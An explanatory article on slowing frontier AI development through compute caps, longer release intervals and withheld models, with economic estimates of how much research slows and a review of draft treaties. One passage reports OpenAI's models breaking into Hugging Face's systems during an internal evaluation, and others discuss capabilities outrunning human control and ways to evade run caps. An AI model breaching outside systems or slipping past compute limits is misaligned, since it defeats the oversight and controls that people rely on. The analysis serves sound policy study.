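# Slowing AI training instead of stopping it: compute limits, longer intervals and withheld releases

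## What can be slowed, and what a full halt would stop

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Many researchers, and by 2026 several heads of those companies, think the models may soon improve faster than people can learn to test and control them. A developer or government with that worry can stop the work or slow it. A full halt ends all work that makes frontier models more capable, although people may go on using existing models. A partial brake is any measure that slows the growth of capability, or limits part of the work behind it, without ending it. The common word in the 2026 debate is "pacing", which means deliberately setting the speed at which developers make AI more capable.

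What a brake achieves depends on which part of the work it limits, so the parts need describing first.

### From first experiment to release

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how its model Claude helps develop new models, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

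AI development starts with experiments, in which researchers train small models to test ideas, such as a new way of filtering the data or a change in the network's design, and then try the ones that work at larger scale. They also have existing models write "synthetic data", text on which the next model will train. A slowdown at this stage could cap the chips available for experiments or restrict which AI models may help with them. Large training runs would continue with existing ideas, so a company could still build a bigger model next month, but it would include fewer new techniques.

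Pretraining is the long run in which a new model learns to predict text and other data from enormous collections. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A single job of that size is hard to disguise, which makes it a natural target for limits. A government could forbid runs above a certain size, or a developer could wait longer before starting the next one. Experiments and further training of already pretrained models would continue.

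This further training is now mostly reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Developers can do this repeatedly to the same pretrained model, so they could still improve their existing models a lot under a ban on new pretraining runs. They could also pause only reinforcement learning, while pretraining and experiments continued.

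Before release, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves. A brake at this stage usually makes it longer, because the next step has to wait for the results. Testing also carries its own risks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that during an internal evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A brake that stopped training but not testing would not have prevented the breach.

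A developer's staff often use a new model well before the public gets it. This is called internal deployment, and its most important use is AI research. A company could limit which employees may use the new model, or let them use only older models for research. Training would continue, as would sales of earlier models.

Release is the last stage, after which the developer runs the finished model for outside customers (external inference). A developer that withholds a release keeps the model from the public and from rivals, but it can still train the model further and use it in house. It also gives up revenue that would help pay for research, which slows the earlier stages a little.

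In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof divides the possible targets for a slowdown into deployment, training, AI research and the computing infrastructure that supports the other three. A moratorium on new data centres would target that infrastructure. felipecalerof objects that it would hit deployment as hard as research, and would also hit specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and carries little of the risk.

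### Training compute and research compute

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is the FLOP used in the run or runs that produce one finished model. Research compute is all the computing a developer uses to improve its models, including experiments, synthetic data generation, failed runs and the final training.

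The common estimate that final training takes about a tenth of research compute is based on one laboratory in one year. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. That total excludes the $1.8 billion cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total.

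This calculation is rough. The GPT-4.5 run alone would cost about $130 million under the lowest assumptions for chips, days and price ($1.50 per chip-hour), and about $1.2 billion under the highest ($3 per chip-hour). Neither extreme is likely, but at the high end that one run would account for nearly a quarter of the $5 billion.

When two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those disclosures to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The share therefore looks fairly certain to be a minority, though not necessarily as low as a tenth. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured money, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often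 during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the arithmetic is probably higher than its share of the spending.

The OpenAI figures are also old, and the split may have changed as the company's compute budget has grown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for how AI might automate its own development, projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for synthetic data and about 20% for training runs.

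If the 2024 split is about right, a government that banned only final training runs would idle $500 million worth of computing and leave $4.5 billion worth in use, and the developer could move the idle chips to experiments. This is the main reason felipecalerof wants to limit total research compute and keep a cap on single runs only as a backstop. The ban would still have an effect while it lasted, because customers don't benefit from a discovery until someone trains a model with it. Some discoveries also need big runs, and felipecalerof concedes that the methods behind today's reasoning models would not have worked on a model the size of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers had run on it.

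### Why speed matters once AI does AI research

If AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems, each model can help researchers develop the next one sooner. A takeoff is a period in which this effect is strong enough that capabilities rise much faster than before. Checks that depend on people do not speed up at the same rate. Suppose it takes six months to test a model thoroughly and fix the problems found. If the pace of progress doubles, capabilities advance as much in those six months as they used to in a year.

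Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, September 2026) reports that the company itself rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude reached at least the level below, doing large pieces under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work.

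In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, after spending 11 weeks examining the company's confidential data. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If these figures are right, halving Anthropic's pace would do little more than return it to its level in 2024 and most of 2025.

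The estimate has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. In the same reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR had results from unreleased models,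 which may explain some of the difference.

### One scale from brake to halt

felipecalerof treats slowing and stopping as points on one continuum of braking intensity, though people often argue about them as rival policies. A cap on research compute shows why. Suppose a developer would use 100 units of research compute next year. With a cap of 90, it would give up some marginal experiments. At 50, it would have to drop whole lines of research. At 5, it might be unable to train anything better than the model it already sells, and at zero it certainly would be. A low enough cap is therefore a halt, even if the law that sets it doesn't call it one.

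A cap on the size of single training runs behaves differently, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of FLOP. Researchers capture this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

If the computing used for training stays at today's level while the efficiency of the algorithms doubles, the next model will be as good as one that would have taken twice the computing today. A fixed cap on the size of training runs therefore only slows progress, even if no developer may ever exceed its current largest run. To halt progress, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as the algorithms improve, or stop the experiments that improve them.

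A full halt has to cover every stage that adds capability: experiments, the pretraining and reinforcement learning of stronger models, and the in-house use of existing models for that research. It can allow external inference and safety tests on existing models. The boundary is not always clear, since a company may use its best model, on the same chips, to write synthetic data one day and do its accounts the next. felipecalerof would count as research any computing that the company controls and whose results benefit its research in some way. Safety work can fall on either side of that line, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful.

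It is hard to tell whether the mildest proposals would slow AI at all. IFP calls "pacing" a vague term and proposes defining it as setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, and giving developers that cross one reasons to move chips and staff into safety research or into wider use of existing models. IFP adds that AI paced in this way might still improve much faster than it does today. Pacing would then be a partial slowdown only in comparison with the even faster progress that would happen without it.

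How long a restriction lasts matters as well as how severe it is. OpenAI and Anthropic both temporarily stopped parts of their work in 2026, and the best-known proposal for slowing AI was for a six-month stop.

### The letters of 2023 and 2026

That proposal came soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", whose signers wanted no one to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a pause. AI models continued to improve. By Anthropic's account, its best model of March 2024 could complete software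 tasks that take a person about four minutes, and its model of two years later could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

felipecalerof thinks that the pause would have achieved little even if everyone had joined in. Six months in 2023 would have come well before the models were capable enough for safety research on them to be most useful, and chips and algorithms would have kept improving in the meantime, ready for use on the day the pause ended (this stored-up progress is an overhang). The criticism is mostly about timing and length. felipecalerof has no quarrel with limits on training runs as such, provided that they last and that limits on research compute go with them.

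In October 2025 the same institute went further and issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was signed by people who worked at the frontier companies themselves. It said that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who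 had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one.

The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed the text.

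The letter's signatories did not all agree on how a slowdown should work or whether it would help. Some left comments beside their names, and The Decoder highlighted several. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for building a shared sense that coordination is necessary, and would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. They could all support a request for the ability to slow down because it leaves open who would slow what, when, and by how much.

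Two claims about partial brakes need testing. Supporters can argue that a brake is more credible than a halt because it requires developers to give up less. A developer that gives up a fifth of its research compute has less to gain from breaking its word than one that has given up everything, so rivals have more reason to believe it. But a small breach may also be easier to hide than a large one, and Anthropic already considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Critics say that a brake only postpones the decision to stop. In their view, a developer that fears what a certain model could do, and reaches that model in two years instead of one, has gained only a year.

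## How much research slows when compute is cut

Halving a developer's chips might slow its progress by less than half. Part of that progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers may be able to find with fewer chips, especially if AI does some of the research. No frontier developer has published a measurement of how much its research slowed after it cut its compute by a known amount. The available estimates vary widely and come from economic models fitted to years in which compute only grew.

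### Freezing the size of training runs

Effective compute combines both sources of progress in one unit by multiplying training compute by algorithmic gain. Researchers measure algorithmic gain by how much less compute a developer needs today to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

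Capability depends on the factor by which effective compute has grown. Cunningham and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in training compute, from a small or large starting point, goes with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The natural measure of pace is therefore the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

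Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold. If a regulator freezes training compute at its present level and algorithms carry on as before, the remaining share of the pace is

ln 3 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.60 = 0.42

Five years of progress at the old pace would multiply effective compute by about 450,000. Algorithmic progress alone, at 3-fold a year, would take nearly twelve years to do the same.

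The inputs to this calculation are uncertain, especially the second. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. The 3-fold figure for algorithms covers only pretraining. Two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and 10-fold, and 6-fold is roughly their geometric mean.

| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Pace left after a freeze | Five years become |
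|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 42% | 12 years |
| 4.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 45% | 11 years |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 53% | 9.5 years |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 59% | 8.5 years |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a freeze on the size of training runs slows AI progress. If the higher estimates of algorithmic improvement are right, a freeze would cut the pace of progress by less than half.

All four rows rest on the assumption that algorithms and training compute simply multiply. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that they don't quite. Algorithmic gains in pretraining have been about 2.5-fold a year for runs at frontier scale and 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the new techniques pay off only in big runs. Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme case, with A for algorithms and T for training compute:

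capability = min(A, T) × T

As long as T is larger than A, better algorithms have their full effect. Once A catches up with a frozen T, further discoveries add nothing and capability stays at T². If this is right, freezing run size would eventually halt capability growth, even without a ban on research.

Counting on this would be unwise. Researchers may have found techniques suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. Under a lasting cap, they would have good reason to look for techniques that get the most out of small runs, as academics with few chips already do.

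### Freezing experiments as well

Another assumption in the calculations so far is that the freeze does not affect algorithmic progress. This is reasonable if only the final training runs stop growing and the developer can keep buying chips for experiments, but much less so if the limit covers all research compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that experiments are the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. Their equation, with one letter changed, is

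dA/dt ∝ A^(1−d) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiment compute speeds up discovery. At λ = 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double the rate of discovery. The exponent d measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. When log E grows at a steady rate, log A eventually grows λ/d times as fast. So if the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rates of both parts of effective compute eventually halve, and so does the overall pace.

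An Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI puts λ/d at about 0.95. If both exponents are set to 1 for simplicity, a complete freeze on compute makes algorithmic efficiency grow by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially. Algorithms that would have become 243 times as efficient after tripling each year for five years would become only 6.5 times as efficient.

The slowdown is slightly smaller when human researchers are included. When Whitfill and colleagues add them to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of capability by about 45% instead of 50%. The formula is linear, so ending the growth of compute would lower it by about 90%, leaving a tenth of the old pace, all of it from hiring. If only the final runs stopped growing, 42% to 59% of the old pace would remain.

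They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the link from effective compute to capability, but it does not test the claim that experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress, and the result depends mostly on that claim.

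They also applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under those projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed the most, because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

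The forecast assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate and that AI contributed no research labour. METR later found that Anthropic's models had begun to improve 1.9 times as fast, largely because of AI, which fits neither assumption.

### Fewer chips, same researchers

A freeze ends growth. A cap can also take away chips that a developer already has, and then the question is how well the researchers manage with what is left. Economists usually describe this with a production function of the CES type (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

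R = [βC^ρ + (1−β)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

R is research effort, which sets the speed of algorithmic progress. C is research compute and L is research labour, the work of thinking up experiments, coding them and interpreting the results. Both equal 1 before the cut. The weight β, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute counts relative to labour.

The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, and ρ expresses the same information in the form the formula needs. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. When σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments that answer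 the same question. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = C^β × L^(1−β), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Now cut research compute to a tenth, keep the staff, and set β to 0.5. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and

R = 1 / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 1 / 5.5

so research runs 5.5 times slower. At σ = 1 it runs 3.2 times slower, and at σ = 2 it runs 2.3 times slower. The extremes are 10 times for perfect complements and 1.8 times for perfect substitutes. If extra effort has diminishing returns the slowdown is smaller. With λ at 0.5, for instance, effort 5.5 times lower slows discovery only 2.3 times.

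The effect on new models is larger than these numbers show, because a developer would also have to shrink its final training runs. Final runs took about a tenth of research compute in OpenAI's 2024 budget, so a developer with that budget could repeat its present final runs under such a cap only by giving up every experiment. Suppose it shrinks them tenfold and then holds them at that size, with σ at 1. All further progress would come from algorithms, which would improve at 1/3.2 of their old speed, so overall progress would fall to 13% of its original pace. A model trained from scratch would also be worse than last year's until algorithms had improved tenfold, which would take more than six years at that speed. The developer could shorten the wait by continuing to train its existing models.

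### What the laboratories' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct attempt to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily replace people, the companies should have added a great deal of compute per employee in response. Whitfill and Wu regressed compute per employee on the ratio of researchers' pay to the price of a FLOP, and the slope is σ.

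The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. With this elasticity and β at 0.5, cutting compute to a tenth would slow research by a factor of only 2.2.

They then tried a second version, which replaced compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models that a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Researchers may need experiments of that size because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even as FLOP got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero a tenfold cut in experiments slows research tenfold.

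So the same 27 observations yield almost the full range of answers the function allows. The two estimates stayed on opposite sides of 1 in most of the checks, such as using only DeepMind's data or only the years since 2020. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below 1.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts mix researchers with sales staff, and part of their pay data comes from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's reading of that year's budget implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research computing as on final runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant,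 because the regression uses only changes. But assuming a constant ratio also holds constant the number of frontier experiments, whose influence the second version is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their research compute estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

Even so, under the second version, a rule that cuts compute for the largest training runs and for experiments by the same factor need not slow research on algorithms at all. A developer could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each would need proportionally less compute, though the research would now be on smaller models. A limit that cuts compute for experiments while final runs keep growing would slow research far more.

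The weight β is no better known than σ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which effort changes when the input changes by 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, compute's share is β. One cost study they cite found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which puts β near two thirds. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI gives labour two thirds, which puts β near one third. At σ = 1, cutting compute to a tenth slows research by a factor of 4.6 if β is two thirds and 2.1 if it is one third.

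A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly varying how much staff and experimental compute each team receives, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They concede that this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper substitute: asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

### When the researchers run on the same chips

So far L has stood for people, who keep working when chips disappear. AI researchers are different. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

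L = H + A × K / c

where H is human labour, K the compute that runs AI researchers, c the compute that one of them needed at the outset, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. If a cap covers K along with the compute for experiments, it removes part of the workforce too. The table shows how many times slower research runs, with β at 0.5, when both kinds of compute fall to a tenth.

| Elasticity σ | All labour human | Half the labour AI | All labour AI |
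|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 10 |

In the last column, σ no longer matters because both inputs run on compute. A tenth of the compute therefore means a tenth of the research, and moving chips between experiments and AI workers doesn't help. Automation thus makes a cap on total research compute slow research more at first, and it removes much of the uncertainty about the size of the slowdown. Developers seem to be moving towards the right of the table, though nobody outside the companies knows how far. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

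The slowdown may not last, because A multiplies K in the formula, so every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If algorithms still tripled in efficiency each year, the AI workforce would return to its old size in about two years under an unchanged cap. The cap also slows efficiency gains, so the recovery would take longer than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models better technology as both yielding more AI research per chip and shrinking the set of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out any bottleneck from experiments, so it describes the case in which a cap would lose its effect fastest.

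When compute is fixed, progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and otherwise dies away. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher spends three months writing three papers, and the findings halve the computing it needs, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two finish in two months and progress accelerates, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. The best data he had, from Epoch AI on image recognition, put the real figure just inside the range where progress accelerates, but he thought the data were too noisy to rely on.

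Cunningham and colleagues use newer data to ask the same question about language models. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow ever faster with no growth in staff or compute. This requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1: algorithms with respect to research effort, effort with respect to capability, and capability with respect to algorithms. They set the first at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have each grown about 3-fold a year. The third is 6.5 when they measure capability by Epoch's index, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point gain on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must make research about 15% more productive.

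They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when they added almost nothing to productivity. The staff probably overestimated, and productivity at their own tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole, so 9% is closer to an upper limit. On these numbers, a freeze on compute would make progress gradually slow to a stop.

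But the threshold depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year while research inputs triple, the first elasticity is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the reported gain. Research inputs may also be growing faster than that, given OpenAI's 100-fold figure, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note on the website of METR (2026), and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper adds that the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the gain is below the threshold, a regulator could freeze compute and wait, but if it is above, progress would keep speeding up under a freeze, and the regulator would have to keep removing chips or restrict the use of AI in research.

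The need to run experiments is the most likely limit on how fast a large AI workforce could make progress. Davidson considered it the strongest objection to predictions of very fast progress, but not a decisive one. He argued that AI researchers with unlimited patience could catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs as soon as the answer is clear, and spend weeks learning more from each result. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompting, better tools, or fine-tuning, which often takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training run.

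In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements quickly but stalled after a few thousand dollars of computing per attempt, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents apparently ran out of easy ideas well before chips ran short. This is evidence only about one small, well-explored problem and the agents of mid-2026.

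### How the AI Futures Model is built

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has combined most of these pieces in one simulation, which its members use to judge proposals for slowing AI. The simulation builds on earlier forecasts, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE then let AI take over a growing share of research tasks before it reached that level, so that AI progress sped up further progress.

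The AI Futures Model represents the research process in more detail, starting with coding. It divides many kinds of coding task between humans and AI systems. These tasks are weak substitutes (ρ = −2, or σ = 1/3), so a few that AI cannot do will slow coding as a whole. Extra coders also get in each other's way, so quadrupling coding labour only doubles its effective amount.

The model then combines coding labour and experimental compute into experiment throughput, the rate at which a company completes experiments, using a CES function like the one above. The two are mild complements, with ρ at −0.155 and σ therefore about 0.87. Compute also has diminishing returns of its own, because it is raised to the power 0.65 in the function. With equal weights on labour and compute, cutting compute to a tenth divides throughput by 2.2. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate implies a similarly mild slowdown,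 although they found compute and labour to be substitutes, while this model treats them as complements.

Research effort is throughput times "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. It raises software efficiency, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Software efficiency times training compute gives effective compute. More effective compute produces AI with better coding skills and better taste, which in turn increase research effort.

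Two milestones mark its course. The first is Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The group's members have median forecasts for it between 2027 and 2030. The second is an AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

Many of the model's parameters are judgements, because they rest on the same sparse data that left Whitfill and Wu with two answers. The forecasters also fix in advance how a company divides its compute between experiments, training and running AI. A company under a cap would probably divide it differently to lose as little as possible, so the model may overstate how much a cap slows research.

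Better research taste would also reduce the effect of a compute cut, because it needs no extra chips. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. An AI that raised a laboratory's taste by that factor would more than make up for the loss of 90% of its experimental compute.

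## Capping compute: single runs, total research, and shares reserved for other uses

A regulator could cap the operations in a single training run or the total compute a company uses for research in a year. It could also leave the totals alone and require companies to use most of their chips for something other than improving their models. The choice affects how much progress slows, which companies are constrained, and how easily they can get around the rule.

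### A ceiling on a single run

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty that includes a cap on training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Each member state would apply these limits to everyone in its jurisdiction, including its own agencies:

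| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP, but below the bans | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

Training here means any process that adjusts a model's parameters, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A developer planning a run in the supervised band has to hand over its code, its data and a FLOP estimate, and may use only approved techniques. The coalition's technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical or self-driving systems, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

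States would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore evade the supervision threshold but would find it impractical to complete a banned run.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, chose the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but would start regulating at 10²¹. Above that level, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty would also ban possessing or using any model above the ceiling, including those that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training compute was 10 to 50 times the ceiling, so OpenAI would have had to switch it off.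 Even a full halt to training would not require that, and Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the models they have.

A compute cap also has to specify how to count operations. Chips do more operations per second when they store each number in fewer bits, and developers use this to speed up training. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, so a developer could claim that 8-bit operations don't count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

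Nobody knows how large a run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training, so they use FLOP as a proxy and set the limit low to be cautious. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and set a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

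How much a run cap slows progress depends on where it starts relative to the largest existing runs. Suppose a company's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the company will need a little over four years before a new run at the cap can match that model. Until then, it can only train its existing models further, within the lower limit set for such training. A cap far below the largest existing runs therefore nearly halts progress for the first few years and slows it after that.

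A ceiling at the level of today's largest run is a brake from the beginning, and on the growth rates used earlier it would leave 42% to 59% of the old pace. A regulator could also let the ceiling rise. If it doubled every year, in a world where training compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, the remaining pace would be

(ln 2 + ln 3) / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.79 / 2.60 = 0.69

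Experiments can continue under any of these caps, because the limit applies to each run separately. A company may do a thousand runs just below the limit, compare the results and use the best method in the next run. Final runs use a minority of research compute, so a cap on single runs leaves most of that compute unaffected.

Scher and colleagues accept that this would eventually make their ceiling ineffective. At a 3-fold gain per year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A cluster of 16 chips, small enough to go unregistered, could do that much computation in a week. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for consumer computers. Monitoring those might be impossible, and Scher and colleagues think it shouldn't be done.

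Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. After another discovery like that, a cap that had seemed safe could almost immediately be too high, and an approach outside deep learning might need far less compute still.

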